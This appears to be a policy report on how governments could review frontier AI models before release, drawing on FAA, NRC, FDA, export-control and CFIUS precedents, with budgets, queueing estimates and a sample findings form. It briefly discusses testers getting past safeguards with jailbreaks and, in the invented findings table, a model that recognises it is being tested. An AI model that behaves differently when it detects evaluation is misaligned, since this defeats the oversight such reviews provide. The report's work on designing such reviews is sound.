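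### Delegation to Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays the employees who check its planes, and they report to its managers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

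Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA had delegated more and more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated duties. Key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, much more powerful during development.

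An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to an internal Boeing survey had felt such pressure. It also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, so keeping the decision inside government would not have been enough.

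Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf and gives them advisers at the agency they can contact directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with delegated staff can face civil penalties. The law also limits delegation for new critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them.

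The reform helped only partly. In February 2024, an expert panel that the act created reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had made retaliation harder but not impossible. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX in 2019, and did not let Boeing resume part of it until September 2025.

Delegating review to developers is most dangerous for a new feature whose hazards nobody yet understands, and frontier models have many such features. An AI reviewer could accept a developer's results on routine tests if it repeated a sample of those tests, but it should test new abilities and new safeguards itself. The FAA's excuse for delegating, the scale of its work, is also much weaker for AI, because CAISI would not need thousands of people to examine five companies.

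### Private evaluators

The best evidence on auditors who are paid by the companies they audit comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then polluted less.

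A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's hidden abilities, but the incentive is the same. Anthropic's (2026) framework proposes similar protections. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and disclose their funding and shareholdings. The government could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. These are options for lawmakers, but the company's October draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators.

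SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, is one of two proposals by California legislators for overseeing private evaluators. It would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. The 2025 version also offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection would encourage companies to take part, but it would also give them a reason to find the most lenient certifier. Anthropic's framework rejects legal immunity in return for compliance.

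AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is more modest. It would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish details about them and let people report misconduct. Neither bill would make a developer wait for approval before a release. Neither became law in 2025, and their legislative session has since ended, so a bill that had not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

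Khan questions whether the federal government needs private evaluators. The usual reason to license them is that officials have too much to review themselves. Under FedRAMP, for example, private assessors check the security of cloud services because federal agencies use too many for officials to examine each one. But there are only roughly five frontier developers, so Khan argues that government testers could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. They would have no client to please and could work close to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

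Khan is right that the small number of companies makes government testing feasible. But five companies can easily produce 20 models a year, with several checkpoints each. She accepts that a mixed system may make sense if the number of reviews grows. Private groups such as METR and Apollo already exist, although they are small. They can set their own salaries and hire without federal procedures, so government testing would be quicker to build only if Congress gave CAISI similar freedom.

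The strongest argument for private evaluators is their political independence. After the White House stopped CAISI's public reports in June, METR could still publish its own findings. Two former officials told ABC News that CAISI's officials had since been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The administration also plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters think the closer link could bring CAISI more money and influence, but it also makes an outside check more valuable.

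The administration is considering a mix of private auditing and government oversight. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that private auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would work only if the government employed people who could judge the quality of the audits.

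### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would have standing access and could watch a model develop. The pledges are voluntary, so a law would still have to settle who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish.

An embedded evaluator could save days at the start of a review, because they would already know which checkpoint was final and how the safeguards worked. They could also see internal use and incidents that a test of one model would miss. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the company does.

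The NRC partly addresses this problem by stationing resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and normally moving them after no more than seven years. In banking, a 2009 internal review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. AI companies change much faster than power plants, so moving embedded evaluators every year or two would be sensible.

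| | Government testers | Licensed private evaluators | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source of money | Taxes or a fixed levy | Common fund | Common fund or government |
| Main advantage | Secret intelligence and a view across companies | New methods and public criticism | Knowledge of training, incidents and internal use |
| Main threat to independence | The executive | A developer that hires them | Familiarity with the developer's staff |
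| Effect on speed | Quick if the team exists in advance | Can hire quickly, but needs secure access | Work starts before the formal review |

A good system would have government testers make the findings that can stop a release. Randomly assigned private evaluators would repeat part of the work and publish their conclusions. Evaluators embedded at the developers would give early warnings but would not decide whether the model passed.

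### Staff and budgets at CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in the previous two years. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its actual funding at about $15 million because it also has a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years.

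UK AISI has £66 million a year. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at just over one-sixth, apparently because Transformer counts the loan. In October the British government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not say over how many years.

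UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. CAISI does not appear to publish its headcount, but Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

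The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will eventually need closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. These figures cover CAISI's existing tasks, so mandatory review with a legal deadline would probably cost more.

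### How many reviews a team can handle

The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. Its allowances for other overheads, contractors and computing bring the total to roughly $450,000 per post. Suppose a third of the staff carry out reviews in teams of six, while the rest build tests, write standards and do other work. If each review takes 30 days, a team with no gaps between reviews could finish 12 a year.

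| Annual budget | Posts | Reviews at once | Most reviews in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| $20 million | 44 | 2 | 24 |
| $27 million | 59 | 3 | 36 |
| $84 million | 185 | 10 | 120 |

On these assumptions, CAISI's regular budget would pay for one full review at a time. If two developers submitted models in the same week, one would wait about a month for its review to start.

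A reviewer cannot plan to use all this capacity, because models do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each review takes exactly L days. If a single team is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

L × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. A team that is busy half the time is often free when a model arrives, but one that is busy 90% of the time usually has a queue already and too few free days to clear it. The table shows the average wait when L is 30 days. The figures for three teams sharing one queue are approximate.

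| Share of time busy | Wait with one team | Wait with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 days | 3 days |
| 70% | 35 days | 9 days |
| 80% | 60 days | 17 days |
| 90% | 135 days | 41 days |
| 95% | 285 days | 91 days |

Three teams that are busy 70% of the time complete about 26 reviews a year. If they have to complete 33, about a quarter more, they are busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises from 9 days to 41. Real waits might be longer, because developers often time their releases to answer a rival's, so requests for review would bunch together.

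Congress should therefore fund enough staff that review teams spend only about 70% of their time on reviews. The teams can use the other 30% to build new tests, though a budget official might regard it as waste. Larger teams that share work also keep queues shorter than several small offices do, so splitting reviews among agencies by subject would lengthen the queues unless staff could move between agencies.

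### How to shorten a review without weakening it

Shorter reviews also shorten the queue. If the three teams with 33 reviews a year cut each review from 30 days to 20, they would be busy only 60% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 41 days to about 3. The safest way to save those ten days is to move work out of the review period.

The reviewer can do some of this work while the developer is still training the model. AISI has suggested testing a model when it first exceeds the previous best results on general benchmarks, and again after major changes. The reviewer could use early results to identify which experts it will need, but it should still test the final version.

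The reviewer can also agree on file formats, software connections and security rules with each developer long before a submission. Secure computing takes especially long to arrange. Khan points out that CAISI would need classified computers, security clearances for its staff, and channels for receiving secret data from other agencies. If officials begin this work only when a model arrives, the deadline may pass before they finish.

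Reusable tests save time too. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it created, so staff can run them on a new model without rebuilding the software. The Institute for Progress expects that CAISI's tests could go many years without major updates. That looks optimistic, given that METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the strongest models. Automated tests alone are also a weak basis for clearing a model, and AISI does not yet know how often its quick tests miss dangers that its slower ones would find.

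Temporary staff can help in a busy month. CAISI could borrow people from other agencies or universities, although the Institute for Progress considers such arrangements too piecemeal to support even a minimal office. NIST already offers guest researcher positions at CAISI, according to its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that would work alongside the centre. This laboratory could be a more dependable source of extra staff. All temporary staff need clearances and practice with the tests beforehand. Employees on loan from a developer should not review their own company's model or a competitor's.

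A developer can also submit evidence as it becomes ready, as companies do with fast-track drugs. The reviewer could read the training records and safeguard plans weeks before the final model arrives. The risk is that no one reviews the evidence as a whole. The international panel on the 737 MAX found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments. One senior reviewer should therefore follow each model from the first submission, and the developer should finish with a single complete account that lists every change.

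### The risk of becoming a co-designer

The more a reviewer helps developers before the formal review, the more it may have shaped the product. AISI describes the independent evaluator as a "constructive partner" that gives developers feedback on their safeguards. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with developers to measure capabilities and recommend ways to reduce risks. This arrangement suits a body that only advises, because its suggestions make the models safer.

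Advising developers on safeguards would be awkward for a body with a veto. Suppose a reviewer recommends a particular filter in March, the developer spends two months building it, and a new attack defeats it in June. To refuse the release, the reviewer would have to admit that its own advice had failed, and the developer would have good reason to complain that it had done what the government asked.

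The reviewer can avoid most of this by describing the flaw and the result it expects, and letting the developer choose the fix. It should record all its advice, state that early comments do not bind the final decision, and have people who did not give the advice test the finished model. The last precaution requires at least two qualified teams, which CAISI probably could not provide on $10 million a year.

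## Must decisions be public, reasoned and open to challenge?

A body that reviews AI models should publish its decision and main reasons on the day it decides, and a developer whose model it rejects should be able to appeal quickly. A public hearing before every release would take too long and could expose unfixed flaws. The US government currently publishes neither its framework for reviewing frontier models nor its findings.

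### Hearings, findings and appeals

A hearing before the decision lets people outside the agency challenge the evidence while officials can still act on it. This improves safety if someone knows about a danger the officials missed, and the losing side may accept the result more readily if officials have heard its case. Hearings also take the most time. The FDA normally has to announce a meeting of its outside advisers at least 15 days ahead, and the same notice period would take up half of a 30-day AI review.

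Written findings record what the reviewer decided and why. Officials who must write down their reasons may notice a gap in the evidence before they sign, and other testers can check the work later. Writing the findings adds little time if staff start early, as UK AISI does by drafting its reports before it receives the model.

An appeal lets a judge or a more senior official correct a bad decision. It does not delay a model that the reviewer has cleared, unless opponents can suspend the clearance while they appeal. Appeals mainly protect developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the hearing on a stop order takes place at the developer's request. Appeals work poorly without written findings, because a judge cannot easily tell whether an unexplained decision was unreasonable.

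### What nuclear hearings have changed

Congress made nuclear hearings compulsory after officials kept a disagreement about safety from the public. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, although the agency's expert committee doubted that the evidence showed the reactor would be safe there. The agency did not publish the committee's report. In 1957 Congress required it to publish such reports and to hold hearings on reactor applications even when nobody objected. A later law kept the hearing requirement for construction permits.

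In these "uncontested" hearings, the NRC's commissioners question their own staff. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the commission traditionally held them at the end of licensing to check that the staff's review was adequate. For the two newest Vogtle reactors, the staff finished the safety evaluation in August 2011, the hearing took two days in September, and the commissioners voted the following February. For the Kemmerer reactor, the period from safety evaluation to vote was about three months. The hearing does not account for all of that time, since the commissioners would have to read the evidence and vote even without one.

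No uncontested hearing in recent decades appears to have ended in a refusal. At Vogtle, however, the commissioners added a condition requiring the company to inspect and test certain valves in the emergency cooling system. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* calls these hearings unnecessary and duplicative. They rarely change much, but if nobody objects to a plant, they may be the public's only chance to watch commissioners question the staff about it.

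In a contested hearing, someone the plant could affect raises a specific objection, and a panel of legal and technical judges rules on it. These hearings have occasionally changed the outcome. In January 1984 a panel refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality checks. The company got its licence that October, after more inspections and hearings. In 2012 another panel blocked a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because a French company owned the applicant outright, which US law does not allow.

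Contested hearings have also been slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges in *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* that they have historically lasted well beyond 12 to 18 months. Some of that time overlapped with the staff's review, so not all of it added delay.

### How the NRC is shortening its hearings

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to finish public hearings within two years of docketing an application, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Under the act, this limit applies only to the same narrow fast track as the 25-month deadline for a decision.

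The NRC has since relaxed its procedures for uncontested hearings. A rule of April 2026 gave the commissioners more freedom in running them, and a policy statement in June emphasised public participation early in the process. The policy also covers applications already under review, as Exchange Monitor (2026) reported. A bill in Congress would go further and abolish the hearings when nobody asks for one, though people whose interests are affected would keep their right to a hearing. A House subcommittee approved the bill in July, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters.

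In March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed finishing most contested hearings within 8 to 14 months. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that a hearing would start soon after the judges accept an objection, instead of waiting for the staff to finish their review. Firm deadlines would replace non-binding milestones. The independent judges would stay, according to the NRC's *Streamlining the NRC’s Contested Hearing Process*. The NRC published the final rule in November.

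The earlier start could save a lot of time. If an eight-month hearing begins in the fourth month of an 18-month review, it ends six months before the deadline, so it adds no delay. But objectors may have to argue about documents that the staff are still changing, and the judges may have to reopen questions they had already decided. The law firm Pillsbury (2026), which has represented the nuclear industry for decades, supported faster hearings but warned that some of the proposed changes could be counterproductive.

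An eight-month hearing would not fit within a 30-day AI review, even if the two ran in parallel. It would also be hard to decide who could request a hearing. The NRC usually presumes that people living within 50 miles of a proposed reactor have enough at stake to object. An AI model has no comparable local population, and almost anyone could claim that it might affect them.

### Expert meetings and refusal letters at the FDA

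The FDA consults committees of outside experts about some drugs that are hard to evaluate. It posts the evidence before the meeting, the company and members of the public speak, and the experts usually vote, though the FDA does not have to follow the vote. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that the agency approved 97% of the applications its committees supported between 2010 and 2021 and refused 67% of those they opposed. These figures do not prove that the votes influenced the agency, because the agency and its committees reviewed the same evidence.

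Public advice can be useful even when the regulator ignores it. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee overwhelmingly rejected the evidence for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA approved it seven months later, and three committee members resigned. Doctors and insurers could read the experts' objections. Many declined to prescribe the drug or pay for it, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

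When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential. In July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, mostly about drugs it later approved. It released 89 more that September and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed.

The best argument for publishing decisions comes from a 2015 study in which FDA staff compared the agency's refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The companies had left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, they failed to mention it about 40% of the time. AI developers would have the same incentive to describe an unfavourable review selectively, so the public should not have to rely on their summaries.

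### Public thresholds in export control

Export control is closer to AI review because it also involves military secrets. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance limits for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For example, US rules have long covered many products with encryption keys longer than 56 bits. A company can use that number to work out whether the rules apply without learning which codes the NSA can break.

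Publishing a threshold also helps companies avoid it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed versions that fell just below the limits, so the government tightened the limits a year later. An AI regulator could publish which types of ability trigger a review, and at roughly what level, but keep the test questions secret.

Export control is a poorer model for how a regulator should explain individual decisions. The Commerce Department does not normally publish its licensing decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treated two similar companies alike. A company can appeal within the department, but the decisions are hard to challenge in court.

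### The unpublished White House framework

The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models by 1 August 2026 and discussed it with invited companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it did not plan to publish the text, and the June executive order did not require it to. No official version had appeared by early December.

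People who attended the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. A developer that had read the framework might therefore still not know whether it covered a particular model or who would decide.

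Companies outside the meetings knew even less. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favours large companies. A smaller developer could spend months on a model without learning that it needed to leave time for a government review. But the harm to small companies may be limited for now, because the framework appears to exclude many developers with less advanced models.

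The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the records' value is "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The most detailed account is from a little-known blog, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It describes the government's index of the withheld records:

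- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model early. The first dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6.
- The only record about the legal authority for the framework is a draft executive order from May.

The government claimed that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts. Constantin had reported in August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson later said officials would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified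 information. Either part of the text was classified all along, or officials classified it later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

### CAISI's missing reports

The Wall Street Journal first reported in June that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while officials implemented the June order. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted, relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised the official responsible and did not deny the story. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

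Work on the framework was supposed to explain why CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Officials finished the framework in August, but CAISI still was not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

CAISI's silence matters most for the June suspension of Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. If CAISI had published even a one-page finding, outsiders could have compared it with the government's claims about the jailbreak. Transformer also notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some and kept them secret, so the comparison does not show that its testers are worse.

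### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could use it to answer five questions:

1. *What makes a model covered?* Officials could keep the technical tests classified but should publish the types of ability that matter and the standard of evidence. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.
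2. *How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?* De Mooy wants a maximum period, followed by release unless the government invokes a specific legal power to continue the restriction.
3. *Who gets early access?* In August about 100 organisations had it, under criteria that nobody outside the process could read.
4. *What can a developer do about a wrong decision?* It should get the evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to a different authority.
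5. *What will the public learn, and when?* The government should publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It should also announce any restriction promptly and explain the basis for it.

She would allow only five outcomes. The developer could proceed, proceed under conditions, release the model to a limited group, wait for a fixed period while the reviewer gathered more evidence, or face a restriction under a named law.

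De Mooy proposes that a reviewer that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures could cause its authority to expire. Letting the authority expire is risky because an administration that disliked AI review could end it by not publishing the reports. Letting a court compel publication would be safer.

Another reason the administration may avoid formal results is that it denies companies need its permission, and a published decision to let a model "proceed" would look very much like permission. Developers might also advertise the decision as proof that the model was safe, though a statute could ban such advertising.

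### The case for secrecy

Publishing the names of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations to break into to get an unreleased model. The government also says it drew up the partner lists from developers' confidential customer lists, so publication could help rivals poach those customers. These are good reasons to withhold the names, but not to withhold the criteria or the number of partners in each industry.

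Developers might also stop volunteering their models if the government published embarrassing results, although they could not withhold them under a law that required access.

Developers already advertise their models' abilities. Within days of Mythos's announcement, UK AISI reported how many steps of a simulated attack the model could complete, and CAISI itself had published some of its assessments before June. These disclosures weaken any argument from security officials that publishing a detailed result would tell an enemy which model to steal.

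A reviewer can keep its cases confidential and still account for its work. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It doesn't disclose the details of each case, but it publishes yearly figures on its caseload, which came to 342 filings in 2023. Similar figures from an AI reviewer with only 20 cases a year would reveal a little more, because competitors could sometimes guess which model a figure described.

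Secrecy also need not prevent a fair appeal. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind-farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the order concerned national security.

### What to publish and when

Most of a decision can be public immediately if the reviewer separates its conclusions from the instructions for repeating an attack.

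| Publish on the day of the decision | Publish after a repair, or after 90 days | Keep for a court or cleared legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and legal basis | How testers got past the safeguards, in general terms | Working attack code and exact jailbreaks |
| Version tested and dates of access | Detailed scores that would have pointed to an open flaw | Biological or chemical instructions |
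| Types of test and main results | Test questions that the reviewer no longer uses | Test questions still in use |
| Doubts and staff disagreements | Correspondence about extensions | Intelligence sources and partners' names |
| Conditions on release | The developer's reply, if it discusses the flaw | Model weights and training secrets |

The 90-day limit is adapted from software security, where researchers often give a company about that long to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The reviewer should be able to ask a judge for more time if publication would still be dangerous. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so one developer's fix may not be enough.

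The developer should see the document about two days before publication and be able to request redactions. The reviewer should have the final say on those requests, since the developer could otherwise label every bad result a trade secret.

### A sample findings document

A findings document could fit on two pages. The entries below describe an invented model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Proceed under conditions |
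| Version tested | Final checkpoint, with safeguards on and off |
| Days of access | 30 in total, 20 with the final checkpoint |
| Tests run | 30 attempts at a simulated network attack; 12 days of expert attacks on the safeguards; standard biological tests |
| Results | Completed the network attack in 9 of 30 attempts (95% confidence interval 17% to 48%); experts found two jailbreaks, and the developer repaired both |
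| Doubts | The model often recognised that it was in a test; testers did not examine several copies working together |
| Disagreement | One of six testers wanted ten more days |
| Conditions | Hosted release only; a new review before the developer raises computing limits |

The entry for doubts is as important as the results, because a reader who saw only that the developer had fixed both jailbreaks might conclude that the safeguards were sound, when the testers had run out of time to look for a third. Stating the days of access would also show whether the reviewer had the same short access periods that METR and Apollo have complained about.

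Officials may eventually fill in such a form with standard phrases. Specific numbers make this harder, and a private evaluator could check them by repeating some of the tests.

### What an open hearing could reveal

An open hearing is much harder to redact than a document. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was. Settling that in public would have required witnesses to explain how the jailbreak worked while customers could still use the model. An attacker can infer even from a witness's refusal to answer that a subject is worth investigating.

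If decisions were public and open to challenge, competitors could learn a model's release date, its weaknesses and perhaps how the developer trained it. They could also raise objections just to delay a rival. Makers of brand-name drugs have used petitions to the FDA to delay cheaper generic versions. Congress restricted the practice in 2007, but companies kept filing petitions, and the FDA rejected about nine in ten of those it decided between 2011 and 2015.

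Nuclear licensing panels handle sensitive evidence by closing part of a hearing and making the participants promise to keep it confidential. An AI reviewer could similarly accept written objections from a short list of bodies, such as state attorneys general and licensed private evaluators, in the first ten days, and discuss the sensitive ones with them in a closed session. Outside experts could then question the reviewer in public once a year about its past decisions. By then, developers would have fixed most of the models' flaws, and the experts could compare the reviewer's predictions with what the models had done.
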